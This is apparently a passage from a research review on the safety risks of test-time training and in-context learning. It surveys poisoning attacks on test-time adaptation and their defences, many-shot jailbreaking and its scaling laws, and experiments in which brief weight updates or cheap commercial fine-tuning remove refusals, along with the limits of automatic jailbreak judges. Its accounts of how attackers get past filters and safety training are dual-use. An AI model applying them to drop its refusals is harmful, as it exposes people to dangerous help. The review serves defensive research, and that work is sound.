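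Park and colleagues found that their malicious images clustered at low entropy, so many passed EATA's filter. These images made up 20% of each batch before filtering and at least 15% of the images that passed. The filter also does not protect the batch statistics, which EATA computes from all the images, including those it then skips. Targeted attacks on CIFAR-10-C succeeded in 75% of trials against a version of EATA and 72% against TENT, which has no filter.

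Su and colleagues built one attack that a filter should catch and another that should get past it. The first uses images that leave the network uncertain. The second uses images that the network confidently mislabels. It spreads the wrong labels across classes because some methods give less weight to images from an overrepresented class. EATA, which has a filter, scored 82.0% on CIFAR-10-C without an attack, 70.3% against the uncertain images and 54.8% against the confident ones. TENT, which has no filter, scored 26.1% against the uncertain images and 45.9% against the confident ones, so filtering helped more against the attack that wasn't designed to avoid it.

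An operator might instead reject images whose internal activations look unlike those of normal images. This looks unpromising, because Su and colleagues found that the confident attack did more harm when the poisoned images had to produce activations like those of clean ones. EATA's accuracy fell to 54.8% with this requirement and to 79.8% without it. They argue that the poison's effects carry over more easily to benign images when it resembles them. If so, a filter for unusual images would mostly remove poison that was doing little harm.

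### Limiting how far each update goes

An operator can also accept every image but limit how much any one batch can change the model. Running averages of the statistics, which DUA also uses, do this. Park and colleagues' version gives each new batch a fixed weight of 20%. A targeted attack confined to one batch then succeeded in 18% of trials on CIFAR-10-C, about the same as with MedBN. Combining the two defences lowered the rate to 9%.

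An attacker who keeps sending malicious images can get past this limit. After ten batches, about 89% of the statistic comes from those ten. When malicious images arrived in every batch instead of one, accuracy with running averages fell from 78% to 71%. Some of this drop must come from differences between the two tests, because accuracy also fell, from 69% to 65%, with ordinary test-time batch normalisation, which stores nothing.

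Su and colleagues studied limits on the weights, adding defences one at a time to plain entropy minimisation: an entropy threshold, training on randomly altered copies of each image, a slow running average of the weights, and random restoration, which returns some weights to their original values. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10-C under their two attacks, again converted from error rates.

| Defences in use | Confident poison | Uncertain poison |
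|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 56.2% | 56.2% |
| Entropy minimisation only | 45.9% | 26.1% |
| + entropy threshold | 53.8% | 64.1% |
| + altered copies | 76.0% | 80.0% |
| + averaged weights | 79.8% | 80.2% |
| + random restoration | 79.6% | 79.7% |

With all the defences, accuracy under attack was almost the same as TENT's 80.3% without an attack. Training on altered copies made the largest difference against the confident poison. Random restoration helped when used alone, giving 70.3% and 49.3%, but added nothing to the other defences. The ablation tested only attacked models, so it doesn't measure how much each defence reduces accuracy on clean data. The reduction is probably small, because CoTTA and ROID, which use several of these practices, were more accurate than TENT on clean streams from all three datasets.

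SAR and SoTTA also use sharpness-aware learning, which steers the weights towards regions where small changes have little effect on the loss. This is meant to protect against large, noisy gradients. Park and colleagues found that their malicious images produced small gradients, so the technique gave little protection.

### What a fair test requires

The standard for testing defences comes from work on ordinary classifiers. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences published at leading machine-learning conferences. Almost all had already been tested in their original papers against an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. Tramèr and colleagues still got past all thirteen, using known techniques and consistently simpler attacks than those in the original papers.

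Tramèr and colleagues recommend attacking the whole defence, or the one or two components it depends on, with the simplest objective that works. An attacker usually finds a malicious image by adjusting its pixels to increase some loss, so the loss must be high only when the attack succeeds. Otherwise, even a perfect search can fail and make the defence look strong. Searches that follow gradients can also fail when a defence makes the gradients useless. For example, k-Winners-Take-All, one of the thirteen defences they tested, kept only the largest activations in each layer, so tiny changes to an image caused jumps in the output. The tester should then try searches that don't need gradients, or run the real defence but compute gradients through a smooth substitute. They insist that no automatic procedure can replace this work, because each defence needs its own attack.

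Park and colleagues met part of this standard. Their main attacker knows about MedBN and uses the median while optimising the malicious images. In another test, which they call adaptive, they added a term to the attacker's objective to bring the median of the malicious images close to that of the benign ones. With TENT, the added term lowered the attack's success from 18.4% to 7.5% when MedBN was used and from 72.4% to 31.9% when it was not. An attacker who knows the defence can always use the original attack, so the lower success rate is not evidence that the defence is stronger. Tramèr and colleagues advise against additional loss terms unless the attack needs them.

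In a stronger test of MedBN, the attacker would target ρ, which one extreme value can inflate. The attacker would also replace the median with a smooth substitute when computing gradients, because the median's gradient passes through only one activation at a time. Finally, the attacker would optimise against TENT's gradient step, which Park and colleagues' attack omits as an approximation. Su and colleagues' main comparison of adaptation methods does not include MedBN, so it provides no independent check.

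Entropy filtering has had a fairer test. Su and colleagues designed their confident poison to pass the filter, and EATA lost 27 points. The evidence on the other practices depends on which attack a researcher chose. Su and colleagues did not design either of their attacks specifically against averaged weights or altered copies. Hoang and colleagues' repeated misclassified images did exploit the training on altered copies, and they lowered ROID's accuracy on CIFAR-100-C by several times as much as Su and colleagues' attacks did. Training on altered copies therefore helped most in one study but was the weak point in another. CoTTA held up well in both, but neither study included an attack designed against its combination of averaging and restoration.

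Wu and colleagues' attack works only through batch statistics, so they tested their defences mainly on test-time batch normalisation, which has no gradient steps that could make a defence look stronger than it was. In their main text, they describe no attack redesigned for the mixed statistics. Nguyen and Nguyen report that their triggered attack remains effective against existing defences, although their attacker doesn't know which adaptation method the service uses. If that holds up, it is stronger evidence against the defences than a success by an attacker with full knowledge would be.

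### What could transfer to text models

MedBN has no direct use in a Transformer that normalises each token separately, because there are no batch statistics to protect. The median might still help with the gradient steps. Researchers already use it in distributed learning, where a server combines gradients from many computers and some may send false ones. A chat service with one cumulative adapter could take the median of its users' gradients, coordinate by coordinate. This would work only while the attacker controlled fewer than half of the contributions to each update, and it could discard unusual things that individual users wanted the model to learn.

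When a system adapts to a single user or document, it has no other users' gradients to compare with. Taking the median over tokens instead would not solve the problem. In the earlier TTT-E2E example, a hostile document of 20K tokens fills 19 training batches by itself, so the median token in each batch is hostile. Separate adapters stop one user from harming another, for the same reason that Wu and colleagues left single-image adaptation out of their study, but they don't protect a user from a hostile page in that user's own session.

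The nearest equivalent of an entropy filter for text would skip inputs with unusually high perplexity. An attacker could respond with fluent, predictable text, much as Su and colleagues did with confident images. The filter would also conflict with TLM's update rule, which gives the most weight to the queries the model predicts worst.

Limits on the update carry over most easily, because they don't require a batch. In the two-weight example from the first section, the gradient of the harmful answer's log-probability was (2, 1), which has a length of 2.24. If the operator caps each step at a length of 0.1, one step can raise that log-probability by at most about 0.22, whatever the text contains. That would raise the answer's probability from 2% to 2.5%. But twenty capped steps in the same direction can move the weights twenty times as far. The operator would also have to limit the total distance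 from the starting weights, and that limit would restrict useful learning as much as harmful learning.

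## Many-shot prompts, where the weights stay fixed

Limits on weight updates don't help against many-shot jailbreaking, because the attack doesn't change the weights. The attacker fills a long prompt with example dialogues in which an assistant answers harmful requests, then ends it with a new harmful request. With enough examples, the model continues the pattern and answers. The effect lasts only while the examples are in the context. The attack matters for TTT because researchers have measured how its success grows with the amount of hostile text. If training on the same text did similar damage, the curve they found could help predict it.

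### The attack and its power law

Anil, Durmus and colleagues described the attack in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024). It had become practical because context windows, the amount of text a model can take in at once, grew during 2023 from about 4,000 tokens to as many as 10 million. The attacker in their study was a customer with API access to a model, since ChatGPT and Claude.ai did not let users insert invented past turns. Anthropic reported in *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) that it briefed other developers before publishing the work and put mitigations in place on its own systems.

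Anil and colleagues tested Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B on yes-or-no questions about malign personality traits. About 128 examples in the prompt were enough to make all five models give the harmful answers. In tests on Claude 2.0 that also covered violent and deceptive content, the attack failed with 5 examples and worked consistently with 256. On requests for harmful help, the rate of harmful answers was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens.

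They also measured the loss of a harmful answer, which falls as the answer becomes more likely and can reveal progress towards a jailbreak long before the model produces one. The average loss followed a power law in the number of examples n:

average loss of the harmful answer = C × n^(−α) + K

C is the loss with a single example when K is zero, α sets how quickly further examples reduce the loss, and K is the lower limit that the loss approaches as examples are added. When K is zero, plotting the loss against n on logarithmic axes gives a straight line, where C sets the intercept and α sets the slope.

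The numbers in the next table are illustrative, with K = 0. Each cell gives the probability of the harmful answer.

| Examples in the prompt | C = 8, α = 0.5 | C = 16, α = 0.5 | C = 8, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.00001% | 0.03% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.03% | 0.09% |
| 16 | 14% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 37% | 14% | 0.5% |
| 256 | 61% | 37% | 1.0% |

Doubling C means the attacker needs four times as many examples to reach the same probability. Lowering α to 0.1 keeps the attack weak even at 256 examples. Raising K to 1 would also help somewhat, by capping the probability at 37%.

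Probabilities like these make sense for answers of a word or two. In many of Anil and colleagues' plots, a full written answer has a loss in the hundreds because the model could word it in many different ways. For such answers, the law shows a trend but not the chance of a jailbreak.

The same kind of curve fitted harmless tasks, such as logic problems and trivia questions. This suggests that the attack uses ordinary in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had a larger α, so they learned faster from both harmless and harmful examples.

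### What safety training changed

Anil and colleagues tracked the two parameters during the usual safety training, which combines supervised fine-tuning on good answers with reinforcement learning. C rose, so the model became less likely to give a harmful answer to a short prompt, but α did not fall, and each additional example helped the attacker as much as before.

They then trained models to refuse many-shot attacks of up to ten examples and tested them on attacks of up to 30. Again C rose, while α and the floor K barely changed. If α is 0.5, raising the natural logarithm of C by one multiplies the number of examples the attacker needs by e², or about 7.4. This protection is useful when the context window is short but weaker when it is long, and other jailbreak techniques can lower C again.

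Anil and colleagues tested two defences that edit the prompt, using deception requests with 205 examples. The attack succeeded 61% of the time without a defence. Adding demonstrations of refusals lowered this to 54%, and placing written warnings before and after the prompt lowered it to 2%. The researchers left the effect of the warnings on ordinary use for later work.

### Later models and defences

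*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025), which shares an author with the original study, found that training could change the slope after all. Ackerman and Panickssery confirmed the power law on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then fine-tuned the model on about 4,000 examples that mixed many-shot attacks ending in a refusal with ordinary conversations and simple pattern tasks. They also tested input sanitisation, in which the service removes the special markers for user and assistant turns, so the attacker has to use imitations.

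In Ackerman and Panickssery's tests, sanitisation alone flattened the slope on most of the four test sets, and fine-tuning flattened it further. After fine-tuning, the loss still fell with more examples on one set, but was flat or rose slightly on the other three. They kept prompts within 8,192 tokens, and the longest attacks that fitted, with up to 48 examples, almost never worked. On the set where the loss still fell, they estimated that jailbreaks would begin at about 256 examples, or roughly 32,000 tokens. The model also refused fewer harmless requests than before.

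The different training lengths may explain why the two studies disagree. Anil and colleagues trained on attacks of up to ten examples and tested on longer ones. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks with up to 49 or 65 examples, depending on the dataset, so their tests stayed within the trained range. A model could learn to refuse attacks of the lengths it has seen and still comply with longer ones. Settling this would require tests on much longer prompts.

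There is also disagreement about the law itself. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, treat the model as if it were weighing two explanations of the prompt, one in which the assistant behaves well and one in which it doesn't. Each example shifts the odds:

odds of the harmful pattern after n examples = starting odds × rⁿ

Here r is how many times more likely each example is under the harmful pattern. If the starting odds are one in a million and r is 2, the odds are about even after 20 examples. If safety training cuts the starting odds to one in a billion, the attacker needs 30 examples to reach the same point. Under the power law, a rise in C multiplies the number of examples needed. In the Bayesian account, lower starting odds only add a fixed number, so safety training protects less in very long contexts.

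Arora and colleagues fitted both laws to seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and most differences in fit were not statistically significant. In small models trained on synthetic data, the Bayesian law extrapolated better from a few examples. The researchers also compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and found that instruction tuning lowered the starting odds of unsafe behaviour but did not stop many-shot jailbreaking.

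A few examples in the prompt have little effect on some newer open models. In a control experiment for *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski placed five examples in the prompt as earlier turns. Llama 3 at 8B and 70B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 at 8B and 32B refused every request, while ASR@10 was 34% for Qwen2.5 1.5B and 42% for Gemma 7B. The experiment doesn't show how these models would respond to hundreds of examples. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) compared several architectures at different context lengths and listed keeping safety training effective in long contexts as a problem for future research.

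### In-context learning as gradient descent

If a model learned from examples in its prompt through something like internal gradient descent, a prompt curve might be evidence about real weight updates. In a simple case, learning from the prompt and gradient descent are mathematically the same.

Take two examples of an unknown rule, (x = 1, y = 2) and (x = 2, y = 4), and predict y for x = 3. A one-weight model predicts w × x and starts at w = 0. With a squared-error loss, half the sum of (w × x − y)², and a learning rate of 0.1, one gradient step gives

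w = 0.1 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 1

so the prediction for x = 3 is 3. An attention layer can reach the same number without changing a weight. Attention compares the current position with each earlier one and adds up the earlier values in proportion to the match. If the match is the product of the two x values and the layer scales its output by 0.1, the result is

0.1 × [(1 × 3) × 2 + (2 × 3) × 4] = 3

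A second layer can carry out a second step, which moves the prediction to 4.5, closer to the correct answer of 6. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) cites experiments in which Transformers trained on random linear-regression problems learned to work this way. "Preconditioned" means the method rescales the gradient before using it. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that Transformers may also use a related kind of gradient descent to classify examples in their prompts.

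The result doesn't extend easily to chat models. The same 2023 paper notes that a Transformer needs specific weights to implement such an algorithm, and that it is hard even to define gradient descent on general functions for a Transformer to learn. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) points out that models trained on ordinary text were never trained on a stream of regression problems. Arora and colleagues list studies that attribute in-context learning to Bayesian inference, to gradient descent, or to different algorithms depending on the task, the size of the model and its stage of training.

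The power law doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because several processes can produce a curve of the same shape. Anil and colleagues derived similar curves from two simple mechanisms based on induction heads, attention patterns that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next.

Even in the simple case, the analogy concerns a small model represented inside the network's activations. The layers take steps on that model's loss, and the number of steps depends on the network's depth. Extra examples add terms to each step. In TTT-E2E, a longer text leads to more steps, which change the weights that the network uses for everything else.

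### Whether the law predicts harm from updates

In the closest test, Antonelli and colleagues either put five examples in the prompt of a fixed model or trained an adapter on the same five and gave the model only the request. Averaged over seven models, ASR@10 was 10.9% with the examples in the prompt and 94.9% after five training steps. Estimating the damage from the prompt results alone would have badly understated the effect of training on the same text.

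The comparison somewhat favors training over prompting. The examples contained only the first words of a compliant answer, so they were weaker demonstrations than the complete dialogues in a many-shot attack. Training also repeated the examples five times at a learning rate the experimenters chose, and a prompt has no equivalent of either setting.

The damage from training also didn't reliably increase with the number of examples. With five steps on Llama 3 8B, ASR@10 was 98% after training on either one example or five. On Gemma 7B, it rose from 48% to 94%. An exponent can't be estimated from so few points, several of which are close to 100%.

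It would be surprising if a single law held for both reading and training, because they differ in several ways. One difference is which text counts towards the loss. If a dialogue has 50 tokens of question and 150 of answer, a quarter of the tokens in the average loss come from the question, so a system that trains on all its input also learns to write such questions, along with the labels and layout. An attacker cares only about the answers, and the gradient from the rest of the text may help the attack, hinder it or have no effect.

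With gradient updates, the operator can also increase or reduce the effect of the same text by changing the learning rate, which has no counterpart in the power law. The shapes of the curves may also differ. In the illustrative law with C = 8 and α = 0.5, going from one example to two lowers the loss of the harmful answer by 2.3, and going from 64 to 65 lowers it by 0.008. Small gradient steps on texts like text A from the first section would each lower it by about 0.5 until the approximation failed. Real updates probably bring diminishing returns too, as the model learns the text and its gradients shrink, but not necessarily at the same rate as in the power law.

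After too many training steps, the model may stop producing usable text. Antonelli and colleagues found that some heavily trained models repeated a phrase, restated the request or wrote gibberish, which a standard automatic judge counted as successful jailbreaks. They therefore excluded broken answers from their success rates. On Qwen3 32B, ASR@10 was 78% after five steps and 60% after ten. Long prompts can also damage a model's output, but only while the prompt is present. Arora and colleagues ignored the last tenth of each context window because many models got worse there.

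Examples in a prompt also seem to generalise differently from examples used to update the weights. In Anil and colleagues' tests, prompts with examples about discrimination did not get the model to help with deception, though a varied mixture of other topics did. Antonelli and colleagues found that after weight updates on examples from a single category, ASR@10 exceeded 85% for almost every other category.

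The direction of the gradient may be a better guide to harm than the number of examples. *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (2026) studied models of 125 million and 760 million parameters that trained on their own output. For each of 96 possible updates, the researchers compared the gradient on the generated text with the gradient on a passage of real text, then measured how much the update raised the loss on real text. The more the two gradients pointed in opposite directions, the more the loss rose, with correlations between alignment and loss increase of −0.50 to −0.79. An update could fit the generated text well and still raise the loss on real text. The study did not test for unsafe answers, but its gradient comparison is the inner product from the first section, which also applies to unsafe answers.

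### The experiment that would compare the curves

A direct test would begin with one fixed collection of example dialogues and a separate set of harmful requests. For each number of examples, say 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256, the researchers would measure the loss of the same harmful answers under several conditions:

- the fixed model with no examples,
- the fixed model with the examples in its prompt,
- the model after training on the examples, with an empty prompt,
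- the model after training on harmless dialogues of the same length and format, also with an empty prompt.

Training on harmless dialogues would show how much damage comes from updating the weights at all. The researchers would have to repeat the training at several learning rates and step counts, and check that the answers were still coherent. They could then fit C, α and K to each curve. Running the test before and after safety training would be especially useful. If safety training raised C for prompts but barely changed it for updates, an operator could not rely on prompt tests to judge the safety of a model that learns in use.

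No published study appears to have run this experiment over a range of example counts. Antonelli and colleagues compared prompts with updates at only one count, five examples. Feng and colleagues compared updates with a frozen control on identical queries, but all their sessions were the same length, and they trained on requests without answers.

Researchers have compared training at test time with using a longer context more closely for ordinary prediction. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Krause and colleagues, in which a language model that kept training on its test text with a 512-token context matched one with fixed weights and a 2,048-token context. The 2026 paper makes a similar comparison on open models of 1.7 to 27 billion parameters, using contexts of 2K and 32K tokens. Neither experiment measured whether the models gave harmful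 answers.

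## Updates made for one request and then discarded

Some systems that train on their inputs take a few training steps for one request, answer with the changed weights, and then restore the original ones, a step called an episodic reset. In *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, Antonelli and colleagues found that such brief updates can undo a model's safety training. The damage was severe when the attacker could write part of an answer for the model to train on, and much smaller when the model trained only on the request.

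The attacker in these tests is the user, who wants help that the model would normally refuse. The reset protects whoever uses the model next, but it happens after the model answers, so it does not stop this attacker.

### Three settings and their losses

The three settings in the study differ in which text enters the loss. Write x for the harmful request and W for the weights:

- Prompt only: loss = −log p(x; W)
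- Few-shot: loss = −Σ log p(xᵢ, yᵢ; W), summed over a few supplied pairs
- Answer prefix: loss = −log p(s | x; W), where s is the start of an answer to x

In the prompt-only setting, the model trains on the request and then answers it. The loss doesn't include an answer, so any gain in compliance must be a side effect of learning to predict the request. This setting is closest to TTT-E2E, which also trains on whatever text arrives.

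In the few-shot setting, the user also supplies example pairs, none of which contains the request x. Each pair has a different harmful request xᵢ and the first 10 to 20 tokens of an answer yᵢ that agrees to it. The loss covers both the request and the partial answer.

In the answer-prefix setting, the model trains on the opening words of an agreeing answer to x itself, and the loss covers only those words. Antonelli and colleagues use this setting as a stand-in for test-time reinforcement learning, but it gives the attacker more power, because in test-time reinforcement learning the attacker can write only the question.

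The first few words of an answer can matter a lot because that is where a model usually refuses. Suppose a model starts by agreeing to a harmful request in 2% of attempts, and gives the harmful content in 90% of those cases. It then complies in 1.8% of all attempts. If training makes the model start by agreeing in 80% of attempts and changes nothing else, it complies in 72% of attempts, even though the training text contained no harmful information.

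### How they ran the attacks

Antonelli and colleagues used 50 requests from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests for testing jailbreaks. They attacked seven instruction-tuned open models: Llama 3 at 8B and 70B, Gemma 7B, Qwen2.5 at 1.5B and 7B, and Qwen3 at 8B and 32B. They applied LoRA updates to all seven, and also used full fine-tuning, which changes every weight, on the five smaller models. Full fine-tuning needed too much memory for the other two.

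For each request, the system took 1, 2, 5 or 10 training steps and wrote ten answers before the reset. Llama 3 70B marked each answer safe or unsafe. ASR is the share of all 500 answers marked unsafe, and ASR@10 is the share of the 50 requests with at least one unsafe answer, so each request accounts for two percentage points of ASR@10.

The researchers tuned learning rates and adapter settings separately for each model and number of steps, except for the 32B and 70B models, which used values adapted from smaller models. They tuned on the answer-prefix attack and reused the same values in the other two settings, so those values may not have been the best ones for the prompt-only attack.

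### Results on the seven models

The study's headline ASR@10 figures under LoRA are 17% for the prompt-only setting, 95% for few-shot and 93% for answer prefixes, up from 4% without training. Each LoRA figure is the average of the models' best results, with each model's best chosen from the four step counts. The other rows below use a fixed number of steps and average the published results for the seven models.

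| Training steps | Prompt only | Few-shot | Answer prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 1 | 13% | 43% | 54% |
| 2 | 10% | 75% | 81% |
| 5 | 7% | 95% | 89% |
| 10 | 6% | 90% | 89% |
| Best for each model | 17% | 95% | 93% |

The choice of average hardly matters for the two settings with supplied answers, but it matters a lot for the prompt-only setting. A service would fix its number of steps in advance, and no single choice gave more than 13%. Taking the best of four noisy measurements also biases the comparison toward the trained models, since the untrained ones were measured only once. The prompt-only effect peaked after one step and had almost disappeared after ten, but the learning rate generally fell as the number of steps rose, so the rows don't isolate the effect of extra steps.

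Results on JailbreakBench, a separate set of 100 harmful requests, were similar. The best-per-model averages were 23%, 86% and 89%, compared with 5% before training.

Prompt-only results varied widely between models. Under LoRA, ASR@10 rose from 2% to 38% on Qwen2.5 7B, from 8% to 26% on Qwen2.5 1.5B, from 2% to 22% on Llama 3 8B and from 0% to 16% on Qwen3 8B. Gemma 7B never exceeded its untrained score of 10% with LoRA, but reached 18% with full fine-tuning.

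Within a model, the successes clustered on some requests. At its peak, Qwen2.5 7B gave harmful answers in 17.8% of attempts. If every request had had that same chance, about 86% of them would have succeeded at least once in ten tries. Only 19 of the 50 (38%) did, and the model complied with those in nearly half of its attempts. It answered the other 31 safely all ten times. One training step therefore seems to have removed the refusal for some requests but not others.

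Prompt-only updates had little effect on the two largest models. The attack success rate on Llama 3 70B rose from 4% to 8% at best, a difference of two requests, and the rate on Qwen3 32B never rose above its initial 2%. Attacks were much more successful when the attacker supplied text for the model to imitate. After five steps, the few-shot attack reached 94% on Llama 3 70B and 78% on Qwen3 32B, and the answer-prefix attack reached 92% and 96%, respectively.

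Part of this resistance could come from weaker training. In the one-step runs, the product of the learning rate and the adapter's scaling factor was about eleven times smaller for Qwen3 32B than for Qwen3 8B. But with the five-step settings, the other two attacks succeeded on the 32B model and prompt-only training still had no effect.

The models' resistance also depended on the requests. On a set of 48 requests about weapons and illegal drugs, prompt-only updates raised the share that Qwen3 32B answered from 10% to 25%, while Llama 3 70B stayed at 2%. Gemma 7B went from 6% to 75% after one step of full fine-tuning, far above any of its results on AdvBench. The results for the two Qwen2.5 models on this set are weak evidence, because both models answered more than 80% of the requests before any training.

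Antonelli and colleagues also tested the updated models on 100 harmless questions about the same topics as the harmful ones. After two prompt-only steps, the average refusal rate fell from 14.6% to 9.7%, which suggests that the model refuses less in general. They draw the same conclusion for the other two settings, but the figures there are less consistent. For example, one few-shot step under LoRA raised Qwen3 8B's refusal rate on harmless questions from 13% to 61%. The automatic grader could only label each answer as a refusal or not, so it may have counted some broken answers as refusals.

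Few-shot training can also be combined with an existing jailbreak. On Llama 3 8B, the jailbreak alone succeeded on 68% of requests with fixed weights. One training step raised that to 72%, a gain of two requests, and five steps brought it close to 100%. Five steps did just as well without the jailbreak, so combining the two methods matters mainly when a service allows very little training.

### Attacks through a commercial fine-tuning service

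No company offers a dedicated API for test-time training, so researchers who want to try it on rented hardware use fine-tuning services. Antonelli and colleagues used Tinker, from Thinking Machines, to attack Qwen3 8B and GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Tinker lets developers fine-tune open-weight models with simple Python calls while the company manages the computing, according to InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025).

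Training with fewer than five steps failed. The table gives ASR@10 for longer runs.

| Model | Setting | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Prompt only | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 8B | Few-shot | 56% | 2% |
| Qwen3 8B | Answer prefix | 86% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Prompt only | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Few-shot | 86% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Answer prefix | 88% | 98% |

Prompt-only updates had no effect on either model. On Qwen3 8B, this agrees with the local experiments, where the effect had fallen to 2% by the fifth step.

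The fall from 56% to 2% in the few-shot attack on Qwen3 8B probably reflects too much training. The service lets customers set the adapter's rank, the learning rate and the number of steps, but not the scaling factor. Antonelli and colleagues used the same learning rate throughout, four times the one they used in local ten-step runs on the same model. Heavily trained models often produce nonsense, which their scoring counts as safe.

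The estimated cost of an attack is under two dollars. The result shows that the method works on a 120B model through a commercial interface without special tuning. It is weaker evidence about the safety of test-time training, because Tinker's customers decide what to train on. Someone who wants a model without refusals could also download either of these two models and train it privately, given enough hardware. Thinking Machines' *Service Terms of Use* allow the company to monitor customers' use and content but do not require it to. A provider that ran the updates itself, on data it had selected, would be in a different position.

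### Broken answers that a judge counts as harmful

Broken answers from heavily trained models are a sign of overfitting, in which a model learns one short text and loses the ability to write anything else. An automatic judge can misclassify these answers as compliance because they often start with agreement.

Antonelli and colleagues tested their judge on 300 human-labelled answers from JailbreakBench, and it agreed with the human labels on 91% of them. It also marked as unsafe all 50 broken answers they added from their own experiments, although its instructions were to treat answers that began by agreeing but contained nothing harmful as safe. More careful instructions may therefore not be enough to fix this.

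The judge's accuracy fell from 91% on the original 300 answers (27 mistakes) to 78% on the enlarged set of 350 (77 mistakes). Antonelli and colleagues present this as evidence that standard judges overestimate ASR by up to 13 points, but the 13 points are lost accuracy on a test set they assembled. If they had added 100 broken answers that fooled the judge, accuracy would have dropped by about 23 points. The overestimate in a real attack depends on how many of its answers are broken.

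They tested two ways to remove such answers before scoring. One uses simple rules to flag repeated words or characters, copies of the request or of the training text, a very small vocabulary, and abnormally long words. The rules caught 45 of the 50. The five they missed had a neat step-by-step layout with placeholders instead of content.

The other is a second language-model judge, which decides whether an answer is a real attempt or a broken one, regardless of harm. A refusal counts as valid. This judge caught all 50, but it also rejected real answers that JailbreakBench had cut off at 150 tokens, and the number of genuine jailbreaks that the scoring missed rose from 6 to 26. Rewriting its instructions to allow for cut-off text brought the misses back to 6 while still catching all 50, with an overall accuracy of 92.3%.

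In all the attack results, an answer counts as a success only if the validity judge accepts it and the safety judge marks it unsafe. The validity check probably makes the reported attack success rates more conservative. Answers in the attack runs were capped at 512 tokens, so the check may also have rejected some genuine jailbreaks that were cut off.

The validity check solves one problem with automatic judges, but the safety judge still wrongly marked 21 ordinary answers as harmful. Other judges make different mistakes. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared several with human labels on 596 answers. A classifier built for the task found 97% of the harmful answers, but about one in six of the answers it flagged was harmless. Three general chat models used as judges found between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) concludes that reported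 attack success can depend more on the judge than on the attack.

Test-time updates make judging even harder. According to *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), judges become less reliable when an attack distorts the text they grade, or when that text comes from a model they weren't validated on. An updated model can cause both problems. In the study's tests, one widely used judge was right on only 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to plain harmful requests, in a sample split evenly between harmful and harmless answers.

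These judging errors matter most for the prompt-only result, because ASR@10 magnifies rare mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers at random, ten answers per request produce an ASR@10 of about 18% with no jailbreak at all. The same judge gave the untrained models an ASR of only about 1%, which makes this less of a concern, but a judge that reads ordinary refusals correctly may still misread the odd text an updated model writes. The clustering on Qwen2.5 7B is evidence against random errors, though a model that makes the same strange mistake ten times would also produce clusters. People would need to read a sample of the answers to settle this. Judging errors of that size could not account for the 95% and 93% in the other two settings.

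### How much comes from learning on inputs

The few-shot attack is close to ordinary harmful fine-tuning, in which someone trains a safe model on examples of bad behaviour. Researchers already knew that harmful fine-tuning works, and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI has warned in a policy brief that a closed model carries risks much closer to those of an open one if customers can fine-tune it through an API. The new results show how little data and training the attack needs, and that it works even when the weights change for only one request. This matters for services that let users supply examples or that collect them from sources an attacker can edit.

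In the answer-prefix experiments, Antonelli and colleagues compare the trained model with an untrained one that sees only the request. A fairer comparison would also give the untrained model the same opening words and let it continue from there. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, found that supplying the start of an answer, without any training, gets harmful responses from every major family of open-weight models, often with success rates above 95%. An attacker who controls the start of the answer may therefore gain little from the update. The update would help an attacker in a service that trains on such text but doesn't let users begin the model's reply.

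Prompt-only training is the setting most like learning from inputs, and its results are the hardest to interpret. Antonelli and colleagues take them as proof that test-time fine-tuning alone can weaken safety. That claim needs another control, in which the model trains on harmless text of similar length and then receives the harmful request. Without it, we can't tell whether safety weakened because the model learned about the harmful topic or simply because training disturbed its weights.

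One of Feng and colleagues' controls comes close to an independent check. A user sent the same harmful request twelve times in a session, and the service took a training step after each of the first eleven. Compared with a frozen model that received the same messages, ASR@10 rose by at most two points on Qwen3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and a small Gemma 4 model, but from 4% to 26% on Llama-3.1-8B. Antonelli and colleagues saw a similar rise on the older Llama 3 8B, from 2% to 22%. They also found their largest prompt-only gain on Qwen2.5 7B, where Feng and colleagues found almost none, though in the latter study repeating the request had already brought the frozen model to 40%. The set-ups differ, since Feng and colleagues kept the earlier messages and replies in the context, but in both studies the effect varies sharply between models.

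The prompt-only figures may also understate what a determined attacker could do, because Antonelli and colleagues used plainly worded requests without adjusting them to exploit the update. They describe the full attack as a two-level optimisation, in which the outer level searches for the most damaging request and training text, and the inner level is the training the service would do on them. They solved only simplified versions and left the full search for later work. They also built a detector that flags a drop in perplexity on harmful answers, but it missed every successful attack when Feng and colleagues tried it on a session-long adapter.

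In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues argue more generally that testing a model's answers before an update cannot guarantee its behaviour afterwards. The jump Antonelli and colleagues measured between putting five examples in the prompt and training on them fits this argument well.

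## Test-time reinforcement learning with harmful prompts in the stream

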